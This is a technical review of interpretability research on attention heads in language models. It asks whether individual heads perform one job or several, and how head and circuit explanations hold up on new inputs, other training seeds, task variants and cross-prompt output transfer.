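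Kissane and colleagues checked head 10.2 without relying on the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They wrote prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest effect on both tasks. This confirms that the head matters for two tasks that look unrelated, although the result would be the same if the head followed one undiscovered rule that covered both.

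### How finely to divide a head's attention

The number of jobs also depends on what a researcher counts as one job. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) ran Mistral-7B on text from four novels and sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens two to eight places back, or to the token that induction would pick. Oskin excluded the roughly 60% of attention that went to default tokens, which heads attend to when no other token is relevant.

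The median head's most common operation received only 23% of its remaining attention. One head was nearly pure and 1,005 were diffuse. Attending to the previous token was the most common operation for 214 heads, and at least 195 of these must have been diffuse. But when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure. A head that averages over the last 20 tokens would divide its attention among several of the twelve operations, although most people would say it does one thing. The census also covers only where heads attend, not whether they write similar information in each case.

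A head may be the wrong unit to explain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studies a small language model whose clearest previous-token head, L1H1, gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The paper splits the layer's query and key matrices into simpler parts. One query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token, together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Ablating the query part sharply reduced that attention in every head that had shown it.

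The same query part also interacts with a second key part, which is active on 16% of tokens, including punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they draw attention to the last boundary in the text. L1H1 therefore has at least two attention behaviours and shares both with other heads. There is weak evidence that these heads read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to. If so, ablating L1H1 alone would remove only part of the model's previous-token behaviour, along with some unrelated behaviour.

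### A line-width head that also reads years

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. The tool can also split the attention score for any pair of tokens into interactions between features, an approach Anthropic described earlier in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that the tool has since become available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

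One of the heads they studied was already known to help the model work out how wide a line of text is. It does this by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On a broader sample, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours:

- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776". The head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokenizer also splits long words. In "interpretability", the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

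These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples the researchers examined. As a further check, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the head's queries, keys and outputs, and in each case the three behaviours formed separate clusters. They treat the clusters only as a source of hypotheses, because activations can differ visibly without affecting the attention score.

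Years and split words seem to be separate jobs for the head, although in both it joins pieces that the tokenizer has separated. The clusters are evidence for this, and so is a test on the head's weights. Luger and colleagues took a feature for years and looked for the features that the head's weights treat most like it. All of them were about years. If the head had a general rule for joining pieces, we would expect to find features for split words too.

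After identifying the behaviour, the researchers still did not know exactly when it occurs. On individual examples, the attention score came from a feature for "1" and a feature for the three digits after it, which fits every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature interactions had revealed this limit. A test using only years in that range, such as 1776 and 1850, would have supported the broader description.

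A head can do several jobs without its output being ambiguous, because it writes in many directions. It can put information about years in one direction and information about line width in another. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so its output alone doesn't indicate to later components which of its meanings applies. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head uses separate directions or relies on other heads to distinguish the meanings.

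### One general job, or many with the same outline

The second head in *HeadVis* came from earlier research on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. In ordinary text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also helped classify the sentiment of a sentence and track two speakers in a dialogue. In each case, it attended to content that the model had marked as relevant and copied something from that content.

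The evidence that the head does a single job is mixed. Principal component analysis gave one continuous cloud with no clusters, but the features differed completely between examples. For instance, the query feature for multiple-choice questions was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore be doing many jobs that only look alike.

Luger and colleagues examined how the head's key weights transform the feature for "correct answer". In the residual stream, this feature is nearly at right angles to other features that mark relevant content, so the model represents them as almost unrelated. The key weights bring them close together. The same is true of the corresponding query features. The head therefore responds similarly to features that the rest of the model keeps separate, which is what we would expect if it had one general job.

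The researchers' best guess is that a head does the same job on all text, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a few examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. The description "attends to whatever is relevant and copies it" fits the examples partly because it rules out so little. A description would count as evidence of a single job only if it also identified relevant-looking content that the head ignores.

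### A rule that was hard to see in ordinary text

For the third head, a simple rule worked very well on sentences written to test it. The head attends mostly between the names of places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it seemed not to attend between related names. It attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" but not to "Modrić", who played for Real Madrid. They generated 185 sentences that listed five cities as "all cities in" a country, although one of the five was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

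The head's weights are consistent with the rule. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head turns the country into a query and the cities into keys, the similarity is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for cities elsewhere. A negative value lowers the attention score, so the head suppresses attention within a set.

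When the researchers went back to ordinary text, they still found the rule hard to recognise. Some examples had nothing to do with places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. In one passage, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a laugh.

The last example made sense only after the researchers looked at the features. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and mentioned a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the charity's name and written features for Zambia at "a", and the suppression head was reading these. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. The rule explains why attention is low for Zambia, but not why it is much higher for Ivory Coast than for a typical African country.

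Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what this head does with places. They could not separate this part cleanly from the rest, unlike the behaviours of the line-width head. It is unclear whether the examples that don't fit belong to other jobs or to a broader rule that includes this part.

### The case for one job described too narrowly

Chris Olah argues that finding unexpected behaviour doesn't prove that a head has more than one job. Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron detects golden retrievers, and later finds that it responds to U-shaped floppy ears on several breeds. The researcher was wrong about what the neuron detects, but the neuron was always detecting one thing. Olah made this point to defend his view that most induction heads and previous-token heads have one main job.

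Several findings about induction heads support him. Luger and colleagues found one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The standard definition doesn't cover this head because there is no earlier "gleam" to match. But it matches the "ee" sound the way an ordinary induction head matches a token, then copies what came next. Other heads work the same way but match words across languages or match opposites.

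In GPT-2 small, heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, and researchers had wondered why the model needed two in the same layer. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mainly responds when at least two tokens in a row match, while 5.5 needs only one. When they changed a token in passages with longer matches so that only one token still matched, 5.1's average attention to the token an induction head would pick fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's was still 0.43. The label "induction head" fits both heads but doesn't capture this difference.

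A description of a head can be wrong even on a single task. Wang and colleagues concluded that induction heads in the indirect-object circuit write a signal about the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found that the signal mostly records whether that name came before or after "and". They replaced the outputs of the layers containing the induction heads with outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler text, but kept the name on the same side of "and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

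The GPT-2 survey also gives Olah some support on previous-token heads. L4H11, the sharpest of the previous-token heads described earlier, was among the 14 candidates for heads with a single job, because all ten of its top features fitted previous-token behaviour. L1H1 in the small model is a counterexample, since its attention to syntax boundaries depends on a different part of the key from its attention to recent tokens. The two heads come from different models, so "previous-token head" may describe one almost fully and only the main behaviour of the other.

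Looking at random examples of text, as Olah did, usually reveals a head's main behaviour but is likely to miss rare ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests how well a simple average rule predicts what heads do on generic text. In Google's Gemma, some of the most predictable heads could also carry information about a task from one context to another, a role that would be hard to guess from their behaviour on ordinary text.

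Olah accepts that it is hard to tell a head with one job from a head with a strong main job and a few minor ones. He thinks the difference often doesn't matter, because minor jobs interfere only slightly with an analysis of the main one. That is reasonable for explaining the head's average behaviour, but less reassuring for predicting what the head will do on text where a minor job takes over.

### Telling the two cases apart

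Counting the tasks a head helps with can't show whether it does the same job on all text. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found heads that helped with several relations between words and called some of them "general-purpose". It suggests that such a head's output has a shared component useful for several tasks. That would make the head's work closer to one job than to several.

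A better test is whether one description predicts new cases. A researcher would write down the broader rule, use it to predict where the head will and won't attend in text that wasn't used to form the rule, and check the predictions. For the floppy-ear neuron, the rule should predict a response to a spaniel and none to a short-eared dog. If the description needs another "or" to cover each new case, the head probably has several jobs.

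The weights can provide independent evidence of whether two behaviours are one job. If they are, the head should transform their features in similar ways, as the answer-selection head does. If they are separate jobs, a researcher should be able to split the head's weights into several smaller heads, each with one behaviour, that together reproduce the original output. The split has to be in the weights, because the inputs to any head can be sorted into groups, whether or not the head does a separate job on each. Luger and colleagues propose splitting the weights as a more direct test of the line-width head but have not carried it out.

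Ablating the whole head on a narrow task gives the same result in both cases. If $p_b$ is the share of predictions of type $b$ and $\Delta_b$ is the ablation effect on that type, the average effect on all text is

$$\Delta=\sum_b p_b\,\Delta_b.$$

Suppose a head lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on the 1% of tokens that complete numbered lists and by 0.2 nats on another 10% of tokens. A test on lists alone gives an effect of 0.5 nats and makes the head look like a list specialist. On all text, the average effect is 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025 nats, so lists account for a fifth of the head's benefit. These numbers would be the same whether the head used one rule for both types of token or two unrelated ones.

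If the head has two jobs, the 0.5 nats measures its contribution to lists but not the other job, which removing the head would also disable. If it has one broader job, the figure measures how much that job helps with lists, and a correct description of the job should predict where else the head is useful.

Explanation-preserving ablation can also miss a head's other jobs if the test is too narrow. If a researcher kept only the line-width head's attention from "776" to "1" on prompts about the year 1776, loss might barely rise, even though the head also responds to split words and line breaks. On ordinary text, the same ablation would remove those behaviours, and any resulting rise in loss would show that the description was incomplete. The researcher would then have to examine the affected examples to see whether they involve another job. The same question is open for the part of L10H7's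 behaviour that copy suppression doesn't explain, which could come from a different job or from a part of copy suppression that nobody has described correctly.

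## What happened when head explanations were tried on new inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers usually judge an interpretation by whether it predicts the effect of an intervention, and rarely by whether it predicts what the model will do on new inputs. Testing new inputs can be as simple as changing the year in a fixed sentence, which is how researchers found that the year-reading head in Claude Haiku 3.5 stops responding to years after 1986. Most systematic tests use small models trained on artificial tasks, where it is clear which inputs are new.

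### Simplified heads that stopped matching the model

To explain where a head attends, researchers often simplify it, for example by reducing its queries and keys to a few dimensions and looking for a pattern in what remains. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified head still behaves like the original on new inputs. They replaced the original head in the model with the simplified one, which is a kind of ablation that removes what the explanation leaves out.

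Researchers trained two-layer transformers, with one head per layer, on strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. To predict which type closes next, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer's head used the depth to attend to that bracket.

Friedman and colleagues reduced the second head's queries and keys to four dimensions. On strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, the simplified model gave the same answer as the original nearly every time. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so anyone who used it to predict the original's behavior would have expected failures that didn't happen. A version with eight dimensions did badly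 at some depths just beyond the training limit, such as 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The reduced versions seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that the model needed for harder strings.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It gave all of the head's attention to the bracket with the highest score, much as Redwood had substituted an idealised pattern for its previous-token heads. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new arrangements. It diverged only on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. On these strings, the real head often still gave the right bracket its highest score, but too much of its attention went to other brackets. The description "attends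 to the last open bracket" therefore held on new arrangements but failed on deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger models that predicted the next character of code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions. The gap stood out for one head, which appeared to be an induction head. Among repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, simplifying this head left 75% of the predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages the model had not trained on. The gap was smaller for whitespace and keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap.

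The reduced dimensions came from training data, so including unfamiliar text when choosing them might close some of these gaps, but it wouldn't help with inputs nobody has anticipated. The models were also small, and each test simplified only one part. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would cause larger gaps.

### Predicting a rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues tried to predict behaviour on new inputs from attention patterns on familiar ones. They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to judge whether a string of round brackets was valid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets in the first $j$ positions of a string of length $n$. A model could learn either of two rules:

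- **Counting:** the string is valid if $o(n)=c(n)$.
- **Nesting:** the string is valid if $o(n)=c(n)$ and also $o(j)\ge c(j)$ at every position.

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule or broke both, so the training data could not favour one rule over the other. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings. The new strings, such as "())(", had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were badly nested, so a model that counts brackets accepts them and one that checks nesting rejects them.

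The models behaved very differently on these new strings. No one-layer model learned nesting, while deeper models could learn either rule. A further 18 one-layer models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. Those 18 models can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted about half of the invalid ones.

To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues looked at where its heads attended from the end of familiar strings. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention separated the positions where $o(j)<c(j)$, which violate nesting, from the rest on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the new strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

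The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because hardly any of the two-layer models favoured counting. But Li and colleagues accounted for the models' size and training settings, and report that attention patterns still improved the predictions.

They repeated the test on 79 models that turn statements into questions. The models had learned from sentences like "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions when a subordinate clause's auxiliary comes before the main clause's. Of the models with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary, 76% applied the main-clause rule to new sentences. Of all the models that applied this rule, 85% had such a head.

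### Ablation effects that changed with the input

Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns in the bracket models by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. On the new strings, accuracy often changed a lot, and whether it rose or fell depended on the type of hierarchical head.

Some heads always attended more to positions that violated nesting. As expected, ablation made models with these heads worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Other heads attended to violations only if the final position was also a violation, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. These heads were also a sign that a model had learned nesting, but ablation made such models better at rejecting badly nested strings. The pattern was the same when heads were ablated one at a time or with mean ablation. In the question-forming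 models, ablating the heads that predicted the models' behaviour hardly changed it.

A head can therefore help a researcher predict a model's behavior without contributing to that behavior. Li and colleagues did not determine whether such a head is a side effect of learning nesting or whether it works properly on familiar strings and malfunctions on new ones.

Across the bracket models, the effect of ablation on familiar strings correlated at only 0.24 with its effect on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but not on new ones. The models were almost perfect on familiar strings, so part of the reason may simply be that accuracy hid some of the damage there, as it can in Huang's copying task.

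*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) provides another example, though only in a control condition. A 51-million-parameter model has to repeat a code word after reading some other text. The unfamiliar prompts have a longer gap and distracting tokens. The table gives accuracy at training step 4,000 after ablating heads in the first layer.

| First-layer heads ablated | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
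|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 22.1% |
| Four that attend to the code word | 15.1% | 12.9% |
| Four controls | 84.7% | 34.0% |
| A random set | 83.1% | 20.4% |
| All 16 | 12.9% | 13.2% |

The four control heads seem irrelevant to the task on familiar prompts, but removing them raised accuracy on unfamiliar prompts by 12 percentage points. This is one result from one model, and at step 800 the same ablation had almost no effect on either kind of prompt. It still shows why a near-zero ablation effect on familiar inputs is weak evidence that a head will do nothing on other inputs.

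In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) scored heads in pretrained language models for induction on repeated random tokens, the usual behavioural test, and removed the 50 with the highest scores. The models still did well on ordinary indirect-object prompts. When arbitrary symbols replaced the names, removing those heads lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads did. A labelling task showed the same contrast between ordinary labels and symbols.

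Song and colleagues ran a similar comparison on school mathematics problems. In Llama 3 70B, the difference was clear after they removed 150 heads.

| Heads removed from Llama 3 70B | Ordinary problems | Problems with symbols for names and items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 96% |
| 150 induction heads | 86% | 61% |
| 150 random heads | 89% | 98% |

Judging by the first column, these 150 heads hardly matter for such problems. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on memorised knowledge when a prompt is familiar but needs induction heads when it isn't. The pattern didn't hold in Llama 2 70B, where removing 150 induction heads reduced accuracy from 59% to 21% on ordinary problems and from 87% to 51% on those with symbols. The symbol problems came from just 12 templates, and removing a head meant setting its attention to zero, which may cause damage of its own.

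Large ablation effects may carry over to unfamiliar inputs better than small ones. In Xu's model at step 800, ablating the four heads that attend to the code word reduced accuracy from 98% to 40% on familiar prompts and from 94% to 19% on unfamiliar ones.

### Same task, different training seed

Retraining a model can also undermine an explanation. Xu trained the code-word model six times, changing only the random seed, and identified a different set of heads each time. With seed 42, the main heads were the four in the first layer, while with seed 271 the method identified four heads in the last two of the eight layers.

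The model from seed 271 reached 66% accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, compared with 33% for the model from seed 42. Xu connects this difference to the wider spread of heads that the seed 271 model uses. In that model, ablating the four late heads lowered accuracy on familiar prompts from 52.6% to 27.3%, and ablating the four first-layer heads identified in the seed 42 model lowered it to 25.1%. The seed 42 model didn't need its late layers in the same way. At step 10,000, it still got 94% of familiar prompts right without any of the 32 heads in its last two layers.

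These results show that the models rely on different heads, but they don't establish that the wider circuit causes better generalisation. With only two models, the difference in generalisation could have many other causes. The choice of heads also can't be the full explanation, because the seed-42 model depended on the same four first-layer heads at step 800, when it got 94% of the unfamiliar prompts right, and at step 4,000, when it got only 22% right.

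In a summary of all six runs, Xu reports that ablating one model's heads in another model has no effect. This contradicts the detailed result for the first-layer heads in the seed-271 model.

A researcher who explained only one of these models could easily be wrong about the other, even though both have the same architecture and training task. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this uncertainty affects most research on circuits, because researchers usually study a single model. When they find a circuit in GPT-2 small, they typically don't know whether training from another seed would also produce it.

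### Same task, different wording

New inputs can be simple variations on a familiar task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, one variant of the indirect-object task used three people instead of two, and others changed the grammar or replaced names with single letters.

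For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit automatically, keeping the highest-ranked 5% of the model's connections. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 prompts from each comparable variant, using the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than ablating every component. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise would explain.

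| Task | Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The pairs come from three models: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Fewer than a third transferred both ways, though the total mostly reflects the box task, in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Some of the other failures were much smaller, because the test counted any shortfall larger than the noise as a failure.

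Repeated sequences are the standard task for studying induction, and the circuits found on them transferred in every case. This is consistent with induction being a general mechanism, but Rai and colleagues tested only three variants of the task.

A failure to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanism is completely different. In the median pair that transferred in only one direction, 55% of the connections found in either circuit were in both, compared with 54% in the median pair that transferred in both directions. The circuit for one variant may just lack a few inputs that the other variant requires. A faithfulness score can also be higher for the worse of two circuits, even on a single set of prompts. The test concerns which components a circuit needs, so a description of an individual head could remain correct when the circuit around it fails.

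Researchers can instead find one circuit from a mixture of variants, but a good score on the mixture doesn't mean that the model uses a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama by mixing addition problems with questions about boxes. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so each was nearly useless for the other task. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least matching each separate circuit on its own task. Nearly all of its connections appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them and finding a separate circuit for each group.

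### Moving a head's output into another prompt

If a head's output carries a computation such as addition, inserting that output into a different prompt should make the model add there too. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses this idea to test claims about what heads do. The test deliberately gives later components false information, which ordinary ablation is designed to avoid. For a previous-token head, a researcher could copy the output that records "preceded by Marie" from one text, insert it at some position in another, and check whether an induction head at a later "Marie" attends to that position.

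Quirke compares four kinds of evidence:

1. **Necessity:** ablating the head harms one type of problem more than others.
2. **Decodability:** a simple classifier can read the type of problem, or the operation, from the head's output.
3. **Same-prompt repair:** after an ablation, restoring the head's original output undoes the damage.
4. **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the output to a prompt that asks for a different computation shifts the answer towards the original computation, and does so more than suitable controls.

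The study covers three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The problems involve arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

Time problems in Qwen looked like a promising case. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on any other type of problem. A classifier could read task information from the heads' outputs. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, across the prompt undid 82% of the damage, while restoring it only where the model gives its answer undid 6%. This means the head has most of its effect while the model processes the problem.

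The transfer test moves a head's output from one prompt to another. Suppose one prompt asks what time it is two hours after 3:00 (5:00) and another asks what time it is two hours before 3:00 (1:00). If L0H0 carries the instruction to add, moving its output from the first prompt to the second should make 5:00 more likely. In Quirke's test, moving the head's output from addition prompts to subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

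Without a control, this would look like a successful transfer. But when the output came from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target, the corresponding rise was even larger, at 1.338 nats, or about 3.8 times. The control had no different operation to transfer. Subtracting it leaves

$$1.209-1.338=-0.129 \text{ nats},$$

so none of the increase can count as evidence that the head transferred addition. Other candidate answers rose as well. Quirke concludes that the head's output carried general context from the prompt instead of the operation.

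Seven other heads or groups of heads passed the first three tests but failed the fourth. Restoring the output of one Llama head involved in digit problems repaired all the damage, but moving that output to another prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001 nats. In other cases, the source answer became less likely, or the control had a similar effect.

Quirke leaves open the possibility that the models contain transferable computation, which might lie in MLP layers or in a larger group of heads than the ones tested. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, with 25 problems per type and fixed templates. The head results also lack complete confidence intervals.

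A bigger limitation is that nobody knows whether the test would detect a transferable computation in a head if one existed. Quirke checked the method on cases where a transferable signal was known to exist. In Qwen, adding a known task signal to the residual stream raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small model trained for the purpose, a signal overrode the prompt's instruction, raising the rate from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. But this worked in only one of three training runs, and the signal was in the residual stream, not in a single head's output.

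L0H0 is in the first layer, so its input contains only the prompt's tokens and their positions, before the model has combined them into an instruction. Failing the test is good evidence against calling it an "addition head", but doesn't contradict a narrower description of where the head attends and what it copies.

### Explanations that predicted new behaviour

Under the standard explanation of induction, the model matches tokens by comparing them, so it shouldn't matter which tokens they are or how long the repeated passage is. Song and colleagues tested this by training small attention-only models to copy repeated passages of 10 to 19 tokens, in which some tokens were much more common than others. They then tested the models on passages of 25 tokens in which all tokens were equally common.

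The two-layer model learned to copy and did well on both kinds of passage. The one-layer model learned only which tokens were common, which didn't help on the new ones. In a version with one head per layer, the improvement came suddenly, at around step 2,000. The first head had become a previous-token head, and it attended to the previous token even in completely random text. At the same time, its OV circuit came to match the QK circuit of the second head. If $x$ is the current token's vector and $y$ is the vector that the first head copied from the preceding position, the second head's attention score is roughly

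$$x^\top W_{QK}W_{OV}\,y\approx\lambda\,x^\top y,$$

where $W_{QK}$ comes from the second head, $W_{OV}$ comes from the first, and $\lambda$ is a positive number. For vectors of equal length, this is highest when $x$ and $y$ are the same. The frequency of the token and the length of the passage don't appear in the formula, which helps to explain why copying generalises. This is closer to the theoretical argument Olah asked for than a list of successful tests. It has limits, though, since the model had seen all 64 tokens in training and the match between the two matrices was only approximate.

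Training data also determined whether the mechanism formed. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated passages from a pool of fewer than 740, the models didn't learn to generalise within 20,000 steps. Models trained on a small pool could memorise the passages and make few errors on familiar data, but their attention patterns looked very different from those of the models that had learned to copy.

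Another experiment used models' weights to find inputs on which they would fail. A researcher trained three tiny attention-only models on strings of 24 letters, each made of a random six-letter block repeated four times. To find out how the current letter directly affects the prediction of the next one, the researcher multiplied the matrix that turns letters into vectors by the matrix that turns vectors into logits. If the product has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the score

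$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}$$

is near 1 when a letter raises its own logit and near −1 when it lowers it. In all three models, the score was close to −1. This usually helps, because only one letter in 26 is followed by itself. But it should cause trouble when every letter in a block appears twice in a row, as in "AABBCC".

In the two models for which the researcher gave figures, the average loss on doubled strings was 2.31 nats, compared with 1.24 and 1.40 nats on random strings. Doubled strings belong to the training distribution, but only one in $26^3$, or 17,576, random blocks has this form, so a random test of 1,000 strings would have had about a 5.5% chance of including one.

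The researcher also predicted a difference between two models that performed similarly on ordinary strings. One had two layers, and the other had a single layer that could mix the previous token's key into each key, as in Olsson and colleagues' test of induction. Attention patterns suggested that the two-layer model copied from the first earlier occurrence of a letter, while the one-layer model mostly copied from the latest. This makes no difference on training strings, because every block is the same. If the string begins with two different blocks, such as "XYZRSTABCDEF", the two-layer model should repeat the first block and the one-layer model should repeat the second.

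| Continuation | Loss of two-layer model | Loss of one-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| First block repeated | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Second block repeated | 6.42 | 0.73 |

Both predictions were right, but the one-layer model's preference was weak. These models had at most 10,000 parameters, and the researcher was much less confident about how the two-layer model worked as a whole. An incomplete explanation was enough to predict these differences because they depended on parts the researcher understood.

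Li and colleagues mention two results that are more encouraging. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns to predict a specific counting failure in a model, and confirmed their explanation by constructing an input that worked like a visual illusion. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar ones better than features without such a role. Interventions on familiar inputs can therefore help to predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones, although a head's ablation effect predicted it poorly in the bracket models.
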